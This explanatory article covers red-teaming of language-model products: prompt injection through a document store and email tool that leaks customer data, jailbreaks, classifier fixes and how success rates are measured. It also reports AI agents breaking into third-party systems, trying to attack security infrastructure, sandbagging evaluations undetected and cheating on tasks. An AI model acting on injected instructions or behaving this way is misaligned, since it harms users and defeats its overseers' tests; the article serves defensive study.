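# Repeated red-teaming of language-model platforms: how often to test, what to disclose, and whether publishing details helps attackers

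## What is tested, and who wants the results

Red teaming means acting as a system's adversary to find its failures and fix them. The companies that provide language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team their own models and the products around them. Microsoft alone ran more than 80 exercises on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

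An exercise like this gives the provider a report that lists ways to break its product, with evidence that they work. A bank that plans to offer the product to its customers would want to read the report, as would a regulator, a safety researcher at a rival company or a criminal. The provider has to decide who sees which version and, because the product and the attacks both keep changing, how soon to test again. Security specialists have long disagreed about whether publishing such details helps attackers more than defenders, so the provider has no settled answer to follow on disclosure.

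### What counts as red teaming

The official definitions of red-teaming don't match well. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any testing. NIST's *red team* entry, which comes from ordinary computer security, adds that the group has permission to emulate an adversary's attack. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by third parties. Read literally, that would exclude Microsoft's team, which works for the company whose products it attacks. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that typing hostile prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing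 than to what security people mean by red-teaming. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC have been preparing a specification since April 2025 that is meant to cover both definitions and methods.

Red teamers look for failures that nobody has listed yet, and a single success is enough to show that a failure is possible, as NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test questions that yields a score, so anyone can run it on several models and compare them. A low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score proves little, because a developer can train the model on the public questions.

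In practice, the line between red teaming and benchmarking is blurry. NVIDIA lists manual work as a defining feature of red teaming, but Microsoft's team found fully manual testing impractical once the number of products grew, and now uses software to generate attacks and score the answers in bulk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes such automation as blurring the distinction.

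A penetration test is closer. NIST's *penetration testing* entry gives seven definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to get past a system's security features. But a language model can fail with every security feature intact, for example by promising a customer a refund the company never offered, and red teamers try to provoke such failures too. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues justify this by saying that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when somebody extracts it deliberately.

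NIST defines an *audit* as an independent examination of records and activities against set policies and procedures, so an audit need not involve any attack. An auditor might check whether the provider ran its tests on schedule and fixed the problems they revealed, and would use the red team's report as evidence.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security, using evaluators who played attackers against classified systems. Red teaming reached language models in 2022, when Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues tested models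 of three sizes at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and publicly released all 38,961 of their attacks. ChatGPT came out that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Anthropic has since become more guarded, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an attack on a far more capable model in a few sentences and leaves out the prompts.

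### The model and the platform

Suppose a provider sells a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, to an online furniture shop. The shop has written a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It instructs the model to be polite, talk only about furniture and never give one customer's details to another. Before answering, the assistant looks things up in a document store that holds product manuals, order records and the messages that people send in. It can also send confirmations through an email tool. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The assistant has an output classifier, which checks every reply and email for content such as instructions for making weapons. The platform consists of all these parts, together with the user accounts and the monitoring.

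The classifier is one of several safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model from giving harmful output or taking harmful action. Others include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the line in the system prompt about customers' details.

Suppose a tester, posing as a customer, asks the assistant for something dangerous, and the model refuses. The tester then presents the same request as fiction, and the model answers. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The weakness is in the model, whose training to refuse did not carry over to the disguised request, and other products that use the same model may well share it. The output classifier may still block the answer before the tester can read it. In that case, the shop's customers can't exploit the weakness, and a test of the model alone would have made the product look less safe than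 it is.

Prompt injection is a different attack, and it needs the whole platform. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so that the model acts against its user. For example, a stranger sends the shop a message containing hidden text, and the message goes into the document store with the others. A week later, a customer asks about a late delivery. The assistant retrieves the stranger's message along with the order records, the model treats the hidden text as instructions, and the email tool sends the customer's home address and order history to the stranger. The output classifier lets the email through because an address and an order history don't resemble weapons instructions.

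*The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three ingredients for a leak of this kind: a secret within the model's reach, text from an untrusted source, and a tool that acts on the outside world. The furniture shop has supplied all three. Without the email tool, the stranger's message could not get the data out. The hidden text would never reach the model if the shop kept strangers' messages out of the document store.

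The model is arguably still partly to blame, since it took orders from an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. But a model on its own has no inbox and no customer addresses to lose. Testing the model alone can show that it follows planted instructions, but only a test of the platform can show what an attacker gains from that. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a real case in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data.

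Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that parts which are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and that attackers target the weakest link. They add that, with the right controls, a secure system can contain insecure parts. The shop could make two fixes without changing the model. It could restrict the email tool to the address on the customer's account. It could also adopt a rule David C recommends, that a model processing someone's text gets no more privileges than that person has. A stranger can't send email from the shop's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is processing a stranger's message.

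Despite this, much published testing covers only the model. Majumdar and colleagues criticize this, and Sinha and colleagues cite a literature review that supports the criticism. All 99 papers on AI red teams in the review described attacks on an AI component, but none reported exploiting the conventional software around it. None of the 69 papers on traditional security teams described an attack on an AI component. The review counted only papers, and working teams may be better at testing both. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation at Microsoft that combined prompt injections with the execution of ordinary code to extract private user data.

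A red team at the furniture shop would report two findings, the email leak and the jailbreak. A finding is one weakness that a test has shown, together with the evidence for it. The shop can fix the leak by changing permissions, but it can do much less about the jailbreak, which is mainly the provider's problem.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software bug

In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers found a conventional flaw in a video-processing product, an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal resources. Engineers fixed the flaw by updating the component and cutting it off from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that flaws of this kind are usually reproducible and explainable. But when a prompt draws harmful output from a language model, testers may not know how often it would work again, why it worked, or which other wordings would do the same, and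 there is no faulty line of code to correct. Sinha and colleagues call many AI weaknesses "unpatchable".

So the repair often goes into a classifier instead. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had released to the general public, and got it to identify vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers the technique in Amazon's report and is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has tried yet.

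The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is hard to avoid because programmers and attackers both look for flaws in code and can type nearly the same request. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more honest programmers.

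How serious a jailbreak is depends on how much it unlocks. Many unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons, and a provider will accept many false alarms to stop one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked for this sort of reason. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions across all topics.

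Providers lose business when they block on that scale. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Providers can reduce how often safeguards interrupt users by revising their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and allow, and asked experts to comment on the changes. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still triggered on dangerous material. Two months after the model's launch, the retrained classifier cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%.

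An earlier round of engineering had a similar effect. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare two generations of Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, and the newer one flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. They concede that no defence is perfectly robust. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and another provider's trade-off could be different.

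A description of a jailbreak can stay useful to an attacker for longer than a description of an ordinary bug, which matters to a provider holding an unpublished report. The vendor of a video component can ship an update and then publish the details at fairly low risk to anyone who has installed it. A retrained classifier, however, may stop the exact prompts in the report and still miss similar ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest that weaknesses without a proper fix may need longer delays before disclosure and coordination among more parties.

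### Who wants the results

The possible readers need quite different things from the report:

- The provider's engineers need the full attacks, because they have to reproduce a failure before they can repair it.
- The provider's managers need to know how bad the findings are in order to decide on a release, which NVIDIA says it postpones when a model falls short.
- Customers such as the furniture shop need to judge whether the product is safe to put in front of their own users and which protections they must add themselves, and they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to pass on what they learn.
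- Regulators and government testers, among them the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), need to assess dangers to the public and check for themselves that a fix works.
- Outside reviewers need enough of the evidence to confirm or dispute the provider's account of its own product.
- Other developers need to know the class of attack, since it may work on their models as well.
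- The public, including independent researchers, needs to know what risks remain, and for a new model it usually learns this from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests.
- Attackers need a method that works.

Most of the legitimate readers can do much of their job without the exact prompts. The furniture shop can decide whether to switch off its email tool if it knows that strangers' messages can trigger the tool, how often that happened in testing, and whether the provider has fixed the problem. The engineers need the exact prompts, as does an outside reviewer who wants to repeat the test.

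## How one round of adversarial testing is run

A round of red teaming starts with choosing which harms to look for. The testers then decide exactly what to attack, produce the attacks, judge the outputs and rank what they found. Engineers make repairs, and the testers try to break those too. The round should end with a changed product and a test that catches the same weakness if it comes back. A mistake at an early step, such as attacking the wrong version of the product, can make all the later steps useless.

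### Threats, scope and access

Suppose the furniture shop and its provider want to test the assistant before launch. In their January 2025 account of testing 100 products at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harms a product could do and working back to how somebody might cause them, instead of starting with attacks. The shop might put a stranger obtaining a customer's address near the top of its list of harms and a rude reply near the bottom. The testers should also write down who would cause each harm, because a thief and a confused customer would cause it in different ways.

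To draw up this list, they need to know what the product can do, who uses it and what has already gone wrong. OpenAI based one of its tests on an accident in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools, broke into a third party's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how staff turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

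The accident also shows why a round needs written limits. The shop's testers should agree in writing which accounts and systems they may touch. They should also fill the document store with invented customer records, because otherwise a successful test of the email leak sends a real person's address to a stranger.

They also have to record the exact version they are attacking: the model, the system prompt, the classifier's settings, the email tool's permissions and the contents of the document store. One product name can cover very different setups. The 56% figure for Sol comes from a model running without its production safeguards, and OpenAI warns that the figure does not describe normal use. If the provider updates the model halfway through the shop's round without announcing it, nobody can say which version the findings apply to.

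What testers can find depends on how much access they have. With an ordinary customer account, they learn what a customer could achieve. If they can also switch off the output classifier, they see whether the underlying model would have answered, and may find in an afternoon what an outsider would need weeks to reach. This makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can't switch anything off. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes hiring outside specialists to get past all of the company's defences, as a determined attacker would have to. According to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, yapay zeka güvenliği için bağımsız araştırmacıları şirket içine dahil ediyor* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will get access to OpenAI's internal systems to assess the safety of its models.

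Testers need time as well. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. A tester can provoke a rude reply in half an hour, but probably needs longer to discover a leak that runs through a document store and an email tool.

### People, tools and agents

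People are the slowest and most expensive source of attacks, but they notice things that nobody told them to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that testing still needs people for specialist subjects such as medicine, for unfamiliar languages and cultures, and for judging how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. The material they read can be grim. Feffer and colleagues read model outputs about murder, abuse and self-harm for their study, and warn that reviewing automated tests exposes people to much the same material as writing attacks by hand.

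An automated tool takes a list of harmful requests, disguises each one in known ways (such as framing it as fiction or translating it), sends them to the target and scores the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak are widely used examples. Some tools add a second language model that reads each refusal and rewrites the request to try to get past it. Once the tool is set up, another thousand attacks cost little more than the computing time, and testers can rerun the same attacks next month.

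Setting up a round takes the most effort, according to Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They say operators spend weeks connecting attacks, disguises and scorers, and start again when the results disappoint. They propose having an AI agent do this work. The operator describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 disguises, runs them and writes up the findings. All three authors work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent.

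In the case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, with 68 goals covering harmful content and bias. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual tries, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. The reported attack success rate was about 85%.

That number is too high. It matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but Dheekonda and colleagues list the outcomes of those attacks as 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore come from attacks that the model refused, and the agent rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%, which is still a very poor result for the model.

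The claim to have cut the work from weeks to hours is also weakly supported. Dheekonda and colleagues timed the agent but not a human team on the same job, so their estimate of weeks is based on their own experience. They expect a full assessment, with every method and type of harm, to take days. They also did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they used a single model, Kimi K2, both to write and to grade the attacks.

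They have shown that someone who can't program can run a broad test of a bare model in an afternoon, which is a real gain in coverage. The result is weak evidence about whether the agent can find new kinds of failure, because it chose from a catalogue of known methods and none of its goals resembled the furniture shop's email leak.

Automated attackers can still find serious problems. OpenAI credits intensive automated red teaming with finding universal jailbreaks, which it then used to strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards. It doesn't describe the jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how original they were. A risk specific to AI testers is that one could hold back on purpose and make a weak product look safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection.

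The shop should probably use automated tools to run known jailbreaks in bulk and have people spend their time on the email tool and the document store, where the weaknesses are specific to this product.

### What the testers are told to look for

Testers, whether people or agents, need written instructions, and the wording affects what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, instructions ran from a single line to several hundred words. Some gave examples of attacks or defined what counted as harm, and others left both to the tester. The researchers then ran an experiment to see how much these differences matter.

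The researchers took five sets of instructions that organizations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one named the manufacture of a particular poison. One attacking model used each set to write 100 attacks and refined them against five target models, and a different model judged the answers. After the researchers discarded faulty responses, 20,812 remained.

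| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

Aiming at a more specific harm sometimes made attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm in general worked 13.9% of the time, but those aimed at loss of life worked only 5.1% of the time, probably because explicit requests trigger the model's refusal training. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by 1.31.

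The results for examples and definitions are less reliable. Each of the original five sets of instructions either had them or lacked them, and the rewriting didn't change that, so the comparison is between a few organizations' instructions, which also differ in many other ways. The results for level of detail and type of harm are more reliable because the experimenters assigned both. They also found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable model, first as attacker and then as target. But every attacker in the study was a language model following instructions written for people, and human testers may well respond differently.

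If the shop asks testers to make the assistant say something offensive, they will find offensive replies and miss the email leak. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. Where the exact wording is too dangerous to share, they suggest that a provider instead describe its properties, such as its length and the harms it names.

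### Deciding whether an attack worked

Once the testers have collected the outputs, someone has to decide which ones count as successful attacks. This is easy for the email leak, because they can check whether the address reached the stranger, but generated text is harder to judge. In one case from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for fake news produced a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it was false. An automated judge that only checks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack.

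Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated judges, of the kinds these papers use, on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under the same attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and got 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

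All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the hand labels marked as successes.

A provider comparing the two models could get opposite answers depending on which of these judges it used. OpenAI's moderation classifier made Llama-3 look weaker, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. The classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark, made Llama-2 look weaker, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, although that gap could be due to chance. Some of the disagreement came from errors. OpenAI's classifier was given only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other differences came from what counted as harm. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews that the human labeller counted as harmful.

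Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels can also be wrong. They suggest writing down what counts as harm, having people label a small sample, and choosing an automated judge that agrees with those labels, which takes little work. The judge closest to the hand labels was a language model that had written criteria and gave a yes or no answer. People can also check the verdicts afterwards. Dreadnode's software lets a reviewer overrule the automated judge and then recalculates the totals.

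### Ranking, repair and retesting

The testers write up each successful attack as a finding, with the exact prompts, the output and the version they attacked. They usually have more findings than anyone can fix at once, so they rank them roughly by how much harm each could do and how easily. Software can rank findings badly. For example, the agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built rated a job advert with gendered language as "high" severity, one grade below a complete ransomware program.

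The shop then restricts the email tool's permissions, and the provider can retrain the model or a classifier on the successful jailbreaks. Since these repairs may stop only the exact prompts in the report, the retest should include new variations on the attack as well as the original. It should also include harmless requests, to check that the model still answers ordinary questions about sofas. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

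A model may still have weaknesses after several rounds of repair. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, and Dheekonda and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models stay vulnerable to new techniques.

When a repair holds, the testers add the attack to a permanent set that they rerun after later changes, a practice software engineers call regression testing. The shop needs this because someone may later forget why the email tool's permissions were narrow and widen them again. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier test periods, then tested the model with its newest automated attackers, because old attacks only check for weaknesses already found. On OpenAI's own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol.

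Permanent test sets become less reliable because developers train against them or the answers leak into the training data. When OpenAI measured Astra's hacking skill, the model scored 100% on an existing benchmark. Staff suspected that the answers had leaked, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

### Who does the work

At Microsoft, a specialist team does the attacking, while OpenAI has lately involved its ordinary engineers too. OpenAI holds security sprints, which are short campaigns to find and fix weaknesses. A quarter of its product engineers took part in the previous sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced the next sprint without giving a start date. Researchers from the security firm Cathedral will take part, using OpenAI's own models to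 attack its defences. Four days later, OpenAI announced that another firm, Hacktron, would test its connections to third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

This is closer to conventional security testing than to jailbreaking, since it covers the software around the model.

Some of the most useful findings come from people the provider did not assign to test the model, such as the Amazon researchers who got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

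### Red teaming for show

Critics have long suspected that some red teaming is done for show. In a 2024 survey with the question "silver bullet or security theater" in its title, Feffer and colleagues argued that the practice lacked structure and standards. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate the data for such tests. The researchers argue that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have already caused a public controversy.

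A provider that wants a flattering report can get one without lying, by testing for last year's attacks, giving the testers half an hour and choosing a judge that misses many successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier, for example, missed 21 of the 48 successes in Wan and colleagues' hand labels. This is an argument about the field and doesn't establish how many exercises are shams.

A round can change the product only if someone involved has the power to delay a release, engineers have time to make repairs, and testers can retest the repaired version. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Delays and engineers' time are expensive. According to Reuters' sources, as reported by EconoTimes, extra security controls could slow work at OpenAI and Anthropic and complicate their plans to go public.

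A provider can reasonably decide to leave a finding unfixed if the harm is small or the repair would block too many honest users. It should then record who made that decision and why, so that the finding isn't forgotten.

Outsiders rarely see any of this. Feffer and colleagues found published reports that mention red teaming without describing the testers' instructions. Readers of these reports can't tell whether the testers spent two weeks on the email tool or half an hour asking for rude jokes.

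## What the reported numbers mean

Red teams mostly report results as one of three numbers: the share of attempts that succeed, the hours an expert needs to find a working jailbreak, or the money it takes to find one. No formula converts one into another, and all three depend heavily on how the testers worked.

### From one attempt to fifty

The security company Gray Swan publishes success rates per attempt in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For the chemical-misuse test, the company sends each model jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical weapons, some in a single message and some over a conversation. Among models from November 2026, the attacks succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of those against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

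Both rates look small, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

By this calculation, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon. Against Neon, the chance exceeds 50% after 12 attempts.

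The formula wrongly assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose half of the harmful requests never get through to Astra and the other half succeed 2.8% of the time. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance of breaking a randomly chosen request within 50 attempts falls from 51% to 38%. The formula also overestimates the chance of success when an attacker sends near-copies of one failed attack. It underestimates that chance when an attacker learns from each refusal, or notices which requests get through and concentrates on those.

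Attackers also vary widely. Gray Swan runs public prize competitions to collect new attacks for its tests. It lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, beside its November 2026 competition. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, about three quarters of participants would succeed within 50 attempts. The average participant made more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must account for part of the gap, so the 2.8% average describes neither skilled attackers nor beginners well.

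### When every attack fails

Suppose the furniture shop's testers try 300 jailbreaks on the assistant and none works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the shop, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 3/300, or 1%.

Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A test that finds no breaks therefore can't rule out a break by someone who makes as many attempts as the testers did.

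The bound also assumes that the 300 attacks are independent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compares a model that falls to ten variations of one technique with a model that falls to ten different techniques, and counts the first as having roughly one weakness. By the same reasoning, 300 failed attacks that reword one disguise may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Failed jailbreaks, however many there are, also provide no evidence about attacks the testers didn't try, such as the email leak.

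### The price of a universal jailbreak

Gray Swan counts each break separately, but someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions. Timm and colleagues, whose leaderboard comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and estimate the cost of finding one.

The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums. These consist of 23 ways to frame a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways to transform the text and 6 scripted follow-ups. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand.

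The researchers tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's eight, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called it universal if it then worked on at least 75% of that domain's requests.

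The table gives the July 2026 results for the newest models tested. A jailbreak counts once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-picked attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |
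| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to chance. The dollar figures are much less reliable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lowest price per jailbreak as $24, for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. That is an average, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and many of those jailbreaks may be near-copies.

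Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, wants to be sure it is reliable and gains nothing from near-copies. For the same model and domain, the price rises to $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screening. Cyber also changes from Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four where the researchers found any jailbreaks. The ranking of the models stays the same under all these assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

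The $14,000 figure comes from applying the rule of three to a search that found nothing, so it largely reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. The estimate is the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol. Finding nothing for Grok in biology also contradicts FAR.AI's announcement that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

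Errors in the automated judging probably make the counts too low. People who checked 600 responses found that the judges had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The miss rate reached 33% in biology, which makes the zeros for Grok and Gemini there less convincing. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol, because the people checking found no successes among 200 responses from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

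The test's biggest limitation is that it uses only static attacks, which follow a fixed script whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust to its replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They tested models only through plain chat, without tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Their prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

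FAR.AI has set a pass mark for the test, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand these known types of attack in the five domains. FAR.AI says developers can achieve this with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Failing is therefore strong evidence that a developer has neglected something, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure, especially once developers know which 67 techniques to prepare for. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure, and it plans to update the standard as attacks change.

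### Hours of expert time

UK AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. When AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. The specialists took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second.

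In a talk that month, AISI's Xander Davies reported that some providers' latest models took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The time varies as much within a single model. Davies described one that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a figure for biology is of little use for judging the rest of a product.

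Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", with good reason. Each figure comes from one expert team, and a luckier or better-informed team might finish much sooner. The 10-minute break used an attack that was already public, while the specialists had to invent a new one for the seven-hour break. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But hours and dollars measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and a novice who gets hold of a finished one avoids most of that effort.

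AISI broke every system it tested, and seven months later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two models, Fable 5 and Sol. Both results can be true, because AISI's report predates those models and the two groups searched differently. AISI's specialists invent new attacks when the old ones fail, whereas FAR.AI's software only recombined known techniques. Timm and colleagues themselves say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

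*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. A test made up of static attacks therefore leaves out the most effective ones. The study counted breaks on individual requests, so it doesn't show that a universal jailbreak exists, and FAR.AI had found none in either model.

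FAR.AI's zeros do not show that a team like AISI's would fail. Some safeguards are also more useful than others despite AISI's perfect record, since one that takes seven hours of expert work to break will stop many people whom one that takes 10 minutes would not.

### Scores that count harmless requests

When FAR.AI sent Claude Fable 5 the harmful requests with no disguise, the service blocked 100% of them before the model wrote anything. A product that blocked every question about chemistry would do just as well, because none of the three measures so far penalizes refusing honest users.

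On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Two models could get the same score even if one answers more harmful requests and the other refuses more harmless ones, so the furniture shop would want to see the two shares separately.

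The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out data privacy because the right answer depends heavily on context. A model that leaked customers' addresses could therefore still score well. Developers can also train on the four public evaluations, a problem Gray Swan avoids by keeping its test questions private.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. The open-weight results fairly represent what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but they understate the safety of a service that runs such a model behind its own classifier.

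Gray Swan's tracker is broader, with 17 benchmarks, some of which involve no attacker. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. These percentages appear beside those for chemical misuse, and a hurried reader could think they measure the same kind of thing.

### Before comparing two figures

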